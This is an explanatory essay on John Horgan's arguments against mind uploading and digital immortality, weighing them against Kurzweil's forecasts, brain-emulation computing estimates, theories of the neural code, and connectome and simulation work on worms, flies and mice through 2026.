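# John Horgan's skepticism about mind uploading and digital immortality

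## What mind uploading promises, and where Horgan has written about it

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer or copying of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. The resulting digital mind is called an upload, and digital immortality would be indefinite survival as one. Nobody has uploaded a person or even built a working computer copy of a mouse's brain. John Horgan, an American science journalist, has argued since the 1990s that people will not escape death this way. His main reason is that neuroscientists have not found the neural code, the rules by which brain activity becomes perceptions, memories and intentions. He also calls the hope for digital immortality religious.

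Horgan mostly writes about uploading as one part of the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and transforms human life. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who talked with a friend in the 1950s or earlier about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 another mathematician, I. J. Good, described how this could happen. A machine better than any human at intellectual work could design an even better machine, which could then do the same. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, used the name "singularity" for this process in a 1993 essay. Ray Kurzweil has been the best-known advocate since then. He is an American inventor with dozens of patents covering electronic synthesizers, text recognition and devices for the blind.

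Transhumanism is the wider view that people should use technology to extend their lives and abilities far beyond present limits. A transhumanist can do without the singularity, and a believer in the singularity can do without uploading. Some versions "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff", as an editorial of 2008, IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, put it. (IEEE Spectrum is a magazine for electrical engineers.)

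### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The brain signals through nerve cells, or neurons. Each one receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them along an output fibre called an axon. The signal is a spike, or action potential, an electrical pulse of about a tenth of a volt that lasts about a thousandth of a second. In Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, Horgan notes that spikes are very uniform and do not fade even along an axon a metre long.

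A synapse is the junction where an axon meets another cell and one nerve cell influences another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. According to Horgan, one neuron can connect to as many as 100,000 others, and these connections keep changing as synapses form, strengthen, weaken and dissolve. Neuroscientists generally look for memory in these changes. A connectome is a complete map of the connections between a brain's nerve cells. Knowing that two cells connect is not enough to determine how strongly one affects the other.

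### The case for uploading

People who expect uploading start from the claim that the mind is what the brain does, which many of their critics also accept. The IEEE Spectrum editorial ridicules the promise of eternal life, yet it calls the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and expects machines to eventually reproduce all its functions, including consciousness. Kurzweil told Rolling Stone in 2009 that a person is a software program and that "we have no backup", so the program dies with its hardware.

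The philosophers Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) stated the claim more precisely in *Whole Brain Emulation*. According to the physical Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, which is an idealized mathematical computer, can compute every function that a physical system can compute. If brain activity is a computation in this sense, some program could carry it out. They add that the thesis does not show that such a program could run on a computer of practical size.

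Advocates of mind uploading have in mind a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the signal processing of a particular brain, cell by cell. A simulation, by contrast, only has to match the brain's outward results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent something, because the diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. An emulation would contain the memory trace.

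One of Kurzweil's best-known plans fails this test. He has kept 50 boxes of letters, music and bills that belonged to his father, who died in 1970. He expects a future AI to combine their contents with DNA from the grave and people's memories of his father, and produce a replica he can talk to. Since no scan of his father's brain exists, the replica would be a simulation, however convincing Kurzweil found it.

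A true upload would require engineers to scan a brain in fine detail, turn the images into a model, and run the model fast enough to be useful. Most participants in the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report thought the scan would have to resolve blocks of tissue 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) describes two ways to scan a brain. Technicians could freeze it at about the time of death and image it one very thin slice at a time. By about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells could travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record it from inside. Kurzweil wrote that the model would also need a body, real or virtual, because so much of human thought concerns the body and "a disembodied mind will quickly get depressed."

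Kurzweil expects all this within decades because of the trend that gave his essay its title. He argues that information technology grows exponentially because each generation of tools helps engineers build the next. By his reckoning, the computing speed that a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He concedes that any one technique, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, but he says engineers then move to another, as they did from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors. He expects brain scanning to follow the same course and cites the Human Genome Project as a precedent. Critics calculated from early sequencing speeds that the work would take thousands of years, but the project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

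The argument is weakest in its step from computers to brains. The doubling of chip speeds has been measured, but the argument also assumes that scanners, and biologists' understanding of what the scanners show, will improve at a similar rate, and the genome is a single case in favour of that assumption.

### Kurzweil's forecast and its dates

The phrase Horgan quotes most pointedly, "immortal software-based humans", comes from the abstract Kurzweil attached to his essay in March 2001. The abstract lists such humans among the implications of the singularity, along with the merger of biological and nonbiological intelligence.

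Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do, and that by 2045 people will have merged with the machines and multiplied their intelligence enormously, an event he calls the singularity. In an interview about his 2024 book, he told the American radio programme Science Friday that he was sticking with 2045. *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a September 2026 news item on the Hungarian site itmania.hu, gives the same two dates. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he again defended joining human thought to machines: "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans."

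Neither 2029 nor 2045 is strictly a date for uploading, but the 2001 essay did predict that all the relevant features of a human brain would be completely mapped and re-created in a computer in the third decade of this century. That decade is more than half over, and the largest adult brain for which Zanichelli and colleagues report a full connectome is the fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons. Kurzweil has done better at predicting progress in computers. In 1990 he predicted that a machine would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 2010 he put his overall accuracy at 86 percent, though *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions much lower independent estimates. It also cites his 2009 claim that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty.

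Interest in brain emulation extends well beyond Kurzweil. According to the Allen Institute's 2025 report *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now regard emulating a human brain as a matter of when rather than if, though it is probably a few decades away. Their goal is narrower than Kurzweil's, and the report explicitly excludes the questions of whether an emulation would be conscious or would preserve anyone's personality. Sandberg and Bostrom made "digital immortality" conditional on first settling the doubts about personal identity.

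### The ten-petaflop estimate

How much computing would a brain take? Horgan attributes a simple estimate to believers in the singularity. Suppose that the brain has one quadrillion synapses (10¹⁵), that each handles ten spikes a second on average, and that one spike at one synapse equals one operation in a computer. Then

10¹⁵ synapses × 10 spikes per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second.

A petaflop is 10¹⁵ arithmetical operations per second, so the brain comes out at 10 petaflops. Kurzweil's own sum in 2001 used other figures: 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at every connection, or 2 × 10¹⁶. He assumed a tenth as many synapses working twenty times as fast, and the two differences nearly cancel. The close agreement between the totals is therefore weak evidence for either. (The usual count of human neurons has also slipped, to about 86 billion in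 the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which hardly matters at this level of precision.)

In May 2008, shortly before Horgan first wrote on the subject for IEEE Spectrum, the Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos reached 1.7 petaflops, about a sixth of the 10 petaflops a brain is estimated to need. The fastest machine on the November 2026 list from TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's supercomputers, is LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2,198 petaflops, about 220 times the estimate. If a brain needs only 10 petaflops, the hardware has been available for years.

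But the estimate depends on how much of the brain's biology a model has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom worked out the demand at several levels of detail, and the informal consensus at their workshop was the range in the last three rows below.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | LineShine by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | about 2,200 times enough |
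| Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses | 10¹⁸ | about twice enough |
| Also voltages, currents and ion concentrations within parts of cells | 10²² | too slow by a factor of about 4,500 |
| Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | too slow by a factor of about 4.5 million |

Raw speed may also be the wrong thing to measure. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now mainly the amount of memory and the rate at which processors can exchange data. LineShine's 2,198 petaflops come from a test that suits fast processors. On HPCG, a test that depends far more on moving data, TOP500 lists it at 22 petaflops, only about twice the estimate. HPCG doesn't simulate a brain either, but the gap between the two scores shows that a computer's headline speed is little guide to whether it could.

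Kurzweil called computing capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, and Horgan does not dispute that computers have become fast. He works through the estimate to argue that the obstacle is that the neural code is unknown.

### Horgan's career and his writing on uploading

Horgan earned a degree in English from Columbia University in 1982 and one in journalism the following year. On his website, he concedes his critics' point that he has no scientific training. His first writing job, from 1983 to 1986, was at IEEE Spectrum. He was then a staff writer at Scientific American from 1986 to 1997, when the magazine fired him in a dispute over his first book. He has taught at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey since 2005, and he wrote hundreds of opinion pieces for Scientific American's online edition between 2010 and 2022.

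Horgan's first book, *The End of Science* (1996), was a bestseller in 13 languages. It argues that science has limits and that researchers have already made the deepest discoveries open to them, such as evolution by natural selection and quantum mechanics. Horgan expected them mostly to extend and apply what they know from then on, and he argued that theorists who look for something deeper will produce ideas nobody can test. *The Undiscovered Mind* (1999) extends the argument to the brain and describes how hard the mind has been to explain.

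Horgan's doubts about uploading are part of a general pessimism about science that he held before Kurzweil published the 2001 essay. The physicist and Nobel laureate Philip Anderson coined the word "Horganism" for this pessimism. A reader may fairly suspect that Horgan would have doubted uploading whatever neuroscientists had found. But his pessimism does not make his claims about the brain false, and anyone can check them against neuroscientists' work.

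Horgan interviewed Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and one of Kurzweil's mentors, in 1993. Horgan's *The consciousness conundrum* (2008) appeared in IEEE Spectrum's special issue on the singularity, alongside contributions from the neuroscientist Christof Koch and Robin Hanson, an economist who has forecast an economy run by brain emulations. The Scientific American article updated that piece in 2016. Between 2016 and 2020 he interviewed several thinkers, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, about the singularity and related subjects. In 2023 he started Cross-Check, a free online journal at johnhorgan.org named after his old Scientific American blog. He published "The Singularity Cult" there in October 2025 and returned to his meeting with Minsky in January 2026. His columns on minds and machines continued through that autumn.

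## Horgan's main argument: nobody knows the brain's code

Horgan makes his case most fully in his 2016 Scientific American article on the neural code. He argues that engineers would have to learn this code before they could put a mind into a computer. Neuroscientists have proposed many codes but haven't agreed on one. He concludes that faster computers don't bring uploading any closer, and that forecasts of its arrival within decades have no basis.

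Horgan asserts that uploading requires knowing the brain's code, and he spends most of the article on the state of neuroscience. His example of a solved code is the genetic code, the rules by which a sequence of DNA bases specifies a protein. In his 2013 Scientific American column *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense*, he points out that biologists deciphered those rules decades before the Human Genome Project began. This is a good answer to Kurzweil, who cites the genome project as a precedent for brain scanning, because nobody has comparable knowledge of the brain.

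### The candidate codes

The oldest candidate is the rate code, in which a neuron signals by how often it fires. The British neurobiologist Edgar Adrian isolated sensory neurons from frogs and eels and found that a stronger stimulus made them fire faster, up to about 200 spikes a second. Horgan correctly dated the discovery to the 1920s in 2013, but to the 1930s in 2016. Later experimenters found rate codes in many animals, including humans. But a rate code is inefficient because it ignores the spacing between spikes. Horgan compares it to communicating only by humming at different pitches.

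In a temporal code, the spacing of spikes matters too. If 1 stands for a spike and 0 for a moment without one, the strings 010101 and 100011 contain three spikes each, so they are identical in a rate code but can have different meanings in a temporal code. Six moments allow 2⁶ = 64 strings but only seven counts, from zero to six, so the string can carry up to 6 bits of information and the count at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8. The difference could matter a good deal in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decision-making, where neurons fire only once or twice a second on average.

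In *The Myth of Mind Control*, a Discover cover story about brain implants, Horgan (2004) reported some evidence for temporal codes. Ted Berger of the University of Southern California had spent more than a decade stimulating slices of rat hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, and found that the cells were very sensitive to the timing of incoming pulses. Berger called the evidence for temporal coding "indisputable". But a cell in a dish can be sensitive to timing even if the living animal doesn't use that timing to represent anything.

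Population codes spread information over many neurons. In the 1980s researchers found cells in a monkey's motor cortex, which controls movement, that fired fastest when the monkey moved its hand in a particular direction. The further the movement strayed from that direction, the less they fired. The direction can't be determined from one such cell, since a swerve to either side lowers its firing rate equally, but it can be determined from several cells tuned to different directions. Andrew Schwartz of the University of Pittsburgh and others used these signals to drive a robot arm. When the experimenters tied down the monkey's own arm, it learned to move the robot arm by thought alone, but with an entirely different set of signals.

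Other population codes depend on neurons firing in step. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that synchronized firing at 40 times a second plays a key role in consciousness. Synchrony may also help with attention. Terry Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told Horgan that it increases a signal's effect on the neurons that receive it, which might be how a guest at a noisy party picks out one conversation. Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate, suggested that large groups of neurons representing, say, a dog, a cat and a weasel compete until the best match to the incoming stimulus wins. Walter Freeman of Berkeley thought that spikes only deliver raw sensory information, and that cognition happens mainly in the electric and magnetic fields that ripple through the brain.

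The opposite extreme is the "grandmother cell", a single neuron devoted to one person or thing. Most theorists had dismissed the idea, but Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried revived it with recordings from epilepsy patients, who had electrodes in their brains to guide surgery. One neuron in a patient's amygdala fired only at pictures of Bill Clinton, and did so for a line drawing, a presidential portrait and a group photograph. But the researchers could show each patient only a limited set of pictures, so the cell might also have fired for someone they never showed. Many cells they did not record might also have fired for Clinton.

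These schemes can coexist. Horgan conceded in 2013 that the brain might use all of them, or none. His 2016 statement that neuroscientists "still have no idea what the neural code is" is too strong, because they can read the direction of a monkey's hand from its motor cortex, which is a piece of the code. But nobody has done anything similar for a person's memories and intentions, which an upload would have to preserve.

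### What Koch and Kandel said

Koch doubts that the neural code will turn out to be simple or universal like the genetic code. He told Horgan that codes seem to differ between species and between the senses of one animal. The sounds in words, for example, change within a tiny fraction of a second, while smells come and go much more slowly. Brains may also develop new codes as needed, which would fit the result with the monkey's tied arm. Miguel Nicolelis of Duke University questioned whether "code" was the right word for something so changeable.

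Horgan's best-known source is Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on how sea slugs form memories. In the 2016 article, Kandel says of how brains make minds, "No one has the foggiest notion." The remark had already appeared in *The consciousness conundrum* in 2008, where it concerned how a brain makes a conscious mind. That is a harder question than how a brain stores a memory, on which Kandel had made progress. Koch's remark that "it's difficult to rule out any coding scheme at this time" dates from at least 2004, when Horgan printed it in the Discover article, twelve years before he used it again.

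Neither man takes his ignorance of the code to mean that machines will never have minds. In the same issue of IEEE Spectrum as Horgan's article, Koch and Tononi (2008) wrote that they expected people would "eventually" create consciousness artificially.

Horgan's own estimates have changed considerably. In the 1990s he thought science would never explain how matter makes mind. Horgan (2008), in *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem*, said he was "cautiously optimistic" that scientists would crack the neural code "within the next few decades", because electrodes and scanners were improving so quickly. Five years later he wrote that it might take a century or longer. Such a large shift in five years shows that he has no reliable way to date the discovery, and neither does Kurzweil, although Kurzweil offers a timetable.

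### Neural coding and optogenetics in 2026

Neuroscientists still disagree about what they are trying to decode. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), a podcast episode from December, two neuroscientists and a philosopher debate whether and how brains "compute" cognition. A month earlier, in The Transmitter's *Does cognition happen in brain areas or between them?* (2026), Michael Cole argued that the fundamental units of brain function are "brain flows". If researchers are still proposing basic units, they have not agreed on a code that uses those units. These debates support Horgan's claim that the code is "unknown", but they don't show that the field is stuck, because scientists can argue about foundations while making rapid progress on particular circuits.

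Engineers have built useful devices without the code. Quanta Magazine (2021) explained that brain–computer interfaces use machine learning to find firing patterns that accompany a behaviour, much as a driver changes gear by the sound of the engine. Cochlear implants, which more than 50,000 people had by 2004, send crude signals to the auditory nerve. Many neuroscientists expected them to work poorly, but they work because patients' brains learn to use the signals. Berger hoped that memory chips would benefit in the same way, since "the rest of the brain will adapt around it." An upload would have no living brain around it to compensate for engineers' mistakes.

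The most important new tool is optogenetics, a method for controlling neurons with light. Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel shared a Nobel Prize for it in October 2026. Hegemann and Nagel identified a protein in a green alga that lets charged particles into a cell when blue light strikes it. Deisseroth put the gene into rat neurons, and in 2005 his team used flashes of light to trigger spikes with millisecond precision, according to Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026). With such control, an experimenter can in principle test a code directly by keeping the number of spikes the same, changing only their timing, and seeing whether the animal behaves differently.

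In *My Doubts About Optogenetics, Which Just Won a Nobel Prize*, published five days after the announcement, Horgan (2026) repeated criticisms he first published in 2013. Most of the excitement, he writes, comes from experiments on mice, monkeys and other animals, which reveal little about human illnesses such as depression. The method requires surgeons to drill through the skull and alter the DNA of brain cells. Only one application, for vision disorders, had reached human trials by 2025. He also thinks that any treatments will go to the wealthy, while tens of millions of Americans lack decent health care. He wants the research to continue without the hype.

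The column is about medicine and mentions neither the neural code nor uploading, but one of Horgan's complaints bears on both. He writes that optogenetics alters the cells it is meant to study, so the results might not apply to unaltered tissue. That is a fair caution about any single experiment, but recording alone cannot establish which spikes cause a behaviour. A fellow blogger made much the same point against him in 2013 in Scientific American's *Optogenetics*, praising the method for letting researchers control exactly which neurons fire, and when.

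### Rose's doubts about counting spikes

Horgan takes two further objections from Steven Rose, a British neurobiologist. One is to the estimate that a brain performs ten quadrillion operations a second, which assumes that spikes account for all of the brain's computation. Rose suspects that the brain also processes information at scales above and below single neurons and synapses, through genes, hormones and other means. If so, Horgan writes, the brain's computing power may be many orders of magnitude greater than the estimate.

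That would matter to anyone building an upload, because by Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a model that also tracks small molecules needs a billion times as many operations as a spike-only model. However, a process can influence thought without adding much computation. A hormone that spreads slowly and acts on millions of cells at once would be one example. Rose's objection is strongest for fast chemical events inside individual cells, if those turn out to carry information of their own.

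Horgan's figures are somewhat high. He says the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with up to 100,000 connections, for a total of "quadrillions." Xinhua reports about 90 billion neurons with thousands of connections each. At 1,000 to 10,000 connections per neuron, the total is 90 trillion to 900 trillion, less than one quadrillion. Horgan seems to have treated the maximum number of connections per neuron as typical. Correcting this lowers the spike-only estimate by a factor of about ten at most, which is small compared with the increase Rose has in mind.

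### Unknown or irreducible?

Rose's other objection is a thought experiment about a "cerebroscope", a device that records everything happening in a brain, at every scale, in real time. Suppose it records Rose's brain as he watches a red bus come down the street. According to Rose, scientists could not tell from the recording what he feels, because his response depends on his whole past, including a day in childhood when a bus nearly ran him over. They would need his "entire neural and hormonal life history" and the experiences that went with it. They would also need to know about the society around him, because he would feel differently about buses if terrorists had just attacked one.

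Horgan concludes that each psyche is "fundamentally irreducible, unpredictable, inexplicable", and certainly not simple enough to be extracted from a brain and transferred elsewhere. This is a stronger claim than that the code is unknown, because researchers might yet discover an unknown code, but no research could make uploading possible if minds are irreducible. Horgan has plenty of evidence that the code is unknown, but his case for irreducibility rests on Rose's thought experiment and the fact that brains differ.

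Neural codes do differ between individuals, and the best evidence Horgan has reported comes from rats. Bruce McNaughton of the University of Arizona recorded neurons in the hippocampus while rats ran through a maze. A rat that had learned the maze produced the same firing pattern on every run, and often again in its sleep. But other rats produced different patterns in the same maze, and a rat's own pattern changed when McNaughton moved the maze to another room. McNaughton thought that scientists might at best compile a dictionary of the code for one person, by recording all her neurons, behaviour and reported thoughts for years. They would have to keep revising it, and it would be useless for anyone else.

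Horgan concluded from such findings that every brain has a private code that "can never be broken," as he said on Discover's *Contributors* page in 2004. A year later, in *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?* (Horgan, 2005), he still denied that anyone would read thoughts without consent, but he accepted that scientists could learn how his own brain encodes particular ideas if they implanted thousands or millions of electrodes and he told them what he was thinking. Private codes are a serious obstacle to a machine that reads strangers' minds, but less of one to uploading, which involves a single brain, usually with its owner's cooperation.

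Rose's appeal to history has a similar weakness. The bus that nearly hit him can affect him now only through the changes it left in his brain and body, and the same is true of news of a terrorist attack. Experiments on mice support this view. Lucas (2026), in *2026 Nobel Prize in Medicine Honors Breakthrough*, describes how researchers used light to reactivate a fear memory. Horgan himself mentions a stronger case in a 2013 column for Scientific American, *Why “Optogenetic” Methods for Manipulating Brains Don’t Light Me Up*, in which a group at MIT reported that it had implanted false memories in mice. The remembered events never happened, so the present state of the brain must have been enough to produce the memories. A human life is far richer than a mouse's fear, but nothing in Rose's example suggests that past events affect us in any other way.

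Scientists who had a perfect record of Rose's brain might still not know that a certain group of synapses had to do with a bus. Trouble reading the record would not necessarily stop them from copying it, just as a clerk can copy a page in a language he does not know. Berger made a similar distinction in 2004, when he said that his chips could imitate how a group of neurons turns inputs into outputs, which was "very different" from finding the memory of someone's grandmother in a series of pulses. Unpredictability does not rule out copying either. Edelman told Horgan that a brain never produces the same set of signals twice, even for the same stimulus, but an upload that varied in the same way would be no less faithful.

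Horgan's other statements also fit badly with "irreducible". In the 2008 Scientific American podcast *One Singular Sensation*, he said that there was nothing mystical or supernatural about the brain, which was "just fantastically complicated". If complexity is the only obstacle, extracting a mind from a brain should be extremely hard but not impossible. In April 2016, a reader in IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* took "irreducible" to mean just that a mind would be exceedingly difficult to extract and transfer.

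Even copying a brain without understanding its code would require knowing which features to copy. Horgan made this point in his 2013 column on the big brain projects, and it is stronger than any argument he draws from the cerebroscope. He wrote that neuroscientists "don't know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out." His example was Blue Brain, the computer model built by Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that a human brain could be built within ten years. The model could not see, hear, remember or decide, so nobody could tell whether it had captured the features of a brain that matter.

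## Whether a brain could be copied without being understood

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a 2016 interview with Robin Hanson, Horgan raised his main objection by asking why engineers would be able to emulate brains if scientists can't explain them. Hanson replied that explanation "isn't all or nothing". Biologists only partly understand muscle, bone and skin, yet engineers have built working replacements for many body parts. An emulation replaces the brain's signal processing, so its builders would need to know how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, but not why billions of such cells together can think.

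Hanson compares copying a brain to running an old program on a new computer. A programmer could watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or she could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the original program unchanged. She wouldn't need to understand the program to do this. In the analogy, the program is a person's mind and the old computer is the brain tissue it runs on.

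Hanson listed three technologies needed to copy a brain: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a signal-processing model for every kind of brain cell. He said that none was good enough yet, but that all three probably would be "within roughly a century", or by about 2116, some seventy years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Horgan's 2013 guess for when the neural code would be deciphered was similar, so he and Hanson disagree less about dates than about whether copying a brain requires the code.

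Hanson has the stronger argument on that point, but the programmer in his analogy can look up every instruction that the old computer's processor carries out, and nobody has a comparable manual for a neuron. Horgan's complaint that neuroscientists don't know what to include in a simulation applies fully to Hanson's plan.

### Cells or molecules

The British physicist Richard Jones attacks the analogy itself in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, an essay on his blog, Soft Machines. He thinks the brain is a computer of a sort and that explaining it requires no new physics, but he contrasts it with the processor in a phone. No two chips match atom for atom, yet engineers can predict exactly what a chip will do, because they design its components with sharp thresholds that make small physical differences irrelevant. This clean separation between the physical and the digital makes it fairly easy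 for one processor to emulate another. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect such a separation there. The brain's activity also continually rebuilds its physical structure.

Jones considers the molecule the basic unit of information processing in living things. A protein can work as a logic gate, speeding up a chemical reaction only when certain small molecules are attached to it, and the products of that reaction can switch other proteins on or off. Proteins that change shape also open the pores that carry a spike and adjust synapses when a memory forms. Jones therefore thinks a wiring diagram is necessary but far from sufficient. Modellers would also need the properties of each synapse, which vary between synapses and change over time. In his view, a true simulation would have to work at the scale of molecules, which no foreseeable computer could manage. He is confident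 that nobody alive today will be uploaded and, with much less certainty, doubts that anybody ever will be.

Molecules carry out the brain's work, but a copy might not need to track each one, just as engineers can usually ignore the individual electrons that carry out a phone's work. That depends on whether a few measurable quantities for each cell and synapse can stand in for all the molecules. Jones's point about evolution is a reason to doubt that they can, but he has no measurement showing that they can't. His account of the cell also gives some reason to think they can. Water molecules bombard proteins constantly and at random, so a memory that depended on the exact state of a few proteins would not last long. Memories that survive for decades must rest on something sturdier, though it could still be something chemical that today's scans miss.

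In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including specialists in memory traces, and 70.5 percent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of its connections and the strengths of its synapses. This favours the advocates of uploading, because both are lasting structures. Jones had objected that a scan of a dead brain would miss its electrical state, a loss that matters less if memories are not stored there. But the respondents did not agree on which specific features, or even what scale, are critical to storing memories. The survey also records opinions, not experimental results, and Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preserving people after death.

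Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, defended uploading in Skeptic against an article by Peter Kassan that called it "science fantasy". Hayworth does not expect uploading within the next few decades, but he calls it "a technically achievable, potentially desirable, long-term goal", citing current models in neuroscience and advances in electron microscopy. He also cites a recent method of long-term brain preservation that he believes keeps enough detail for a future upload. If he is right, people alive now could still be uploaded, because their brains could be preserved until the technology exists. Jones doubts that freezing would keep enough detail, because it would disturb a brain's molecules even if it spared the larger structures, but the dispute can't be settled until someone finds out which details an upload needs.

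### From the worm to the mouse

Researchers are studying small animals to find out whether a brain could be copied without being understood. The table shows how much wiring they have mapped and how the human brain compares in size. Most of the figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, but those for the fly come from Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, published in September 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Neurons in a human brain, by comparison |
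|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | all of it, in more than one worm | about 290 million times as many |
| Fruit fly | about 166,000, with the nerve cord | all of it | about 520,000 times as many |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, or 0.2 percent of the brain | about 1,200 times as many |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | |

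The roundworm *C. elegans* is the sceptics' best example. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, after a 15-year project in which they traced neurons by hand on printed micrographs. Forty years later, nobody has a model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has simulated basic crawling. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates 136 of the neurons and zigzags towards a chemical as a real worm does. Its builders checked their cell models against electrical recordings from only five neurons and estimated the others by grouping them with similar cells. Hanson's third technology is therefore incomplete even for an animal with 300 neurons.

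In 2023 researchers used optogenetics to measure how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of the worm's neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes its neuropeptides, the small proteins that carry many of these messages. Jones can fairly cite this as evidence that chemistry matters. But biologists can name the missing substances and may learn to track them, which would require far less than recording the state of every molecule.

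Research on the fruit fly is more encouraging for Hanson. In October 2024 a consortium published the wiring of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons, and Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they gave every neuron identical properties. Each one added up its inputs and fired on reaching a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. The model leaves out almost everything Jones considers essential. Yet Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who also led the memory survey, writes in Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* that it predicted which neurons respond to sensory stimuli and identified pathways behind feeding and grooming. Shiu's team got these results without first deciphering a neural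 code.

Mineault cautions that fly brains closely resemble one another and their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning. A crude model can therefore capture how flies in general respond to sugar and still be useless for recovering what one person remembers.

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026), which Hayworth co-authored, presented the largest wiring map so far. The map covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 125 million synaptic connections, and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour even with AI's help, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Janelia, the American research campus behind the project, calls such work "a first step at cracking the neural code". Horgan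 wants scientists to crack the code before they map the brain, as they cracked the genetic code before mapping the genome, but the fly researchers hope to use the map to find the code.

The largest map of mouse brain tissue, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million software-detected synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the cells. The human sample is a cubic millimetre of the temporal lobe, in which researchers identified about 16,000 cells and fully checked 104.

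In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the tracing of its neurons would add $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better AI has since cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging. Recent work on zebrafish larvae has cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Images of a human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, two thousand times the storage a mouse brain needs.

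Zanichelli and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to mapping a mammal's brain, and costs may keep falling. But they expect physical constraints to prevent anyone from recording every spike from even 90 percent of a mammal's neurons at once for the foreseeable future. Nobody has yet done this in any animal. Modellers would therefore have to infer how most cells behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably. Of Hanson's three technologies, the cell models seem the furthest from being ready.

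### Telling a copy from an imitation

In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself and eating, beside a flickering image of its brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the method. The company's engineers connected Shiu's brain model to a virtual body that other researchers had built, and the two exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from its brain. Eon used a handful of them to make the body walk, turn, groom or feed, and the legs were moved by controllers that other software had already trained. The engineers chose the links between neurons and movements partly by hand. Learning, hormones and states such as hunger were largely missing.

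Zeleznikow-Johnston pointed out that a few simple rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Hanson and Hayworth both advised Eon, and neither backed the claim. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Hayworth as saying he had advised the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence, a comment Hanson reposted. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

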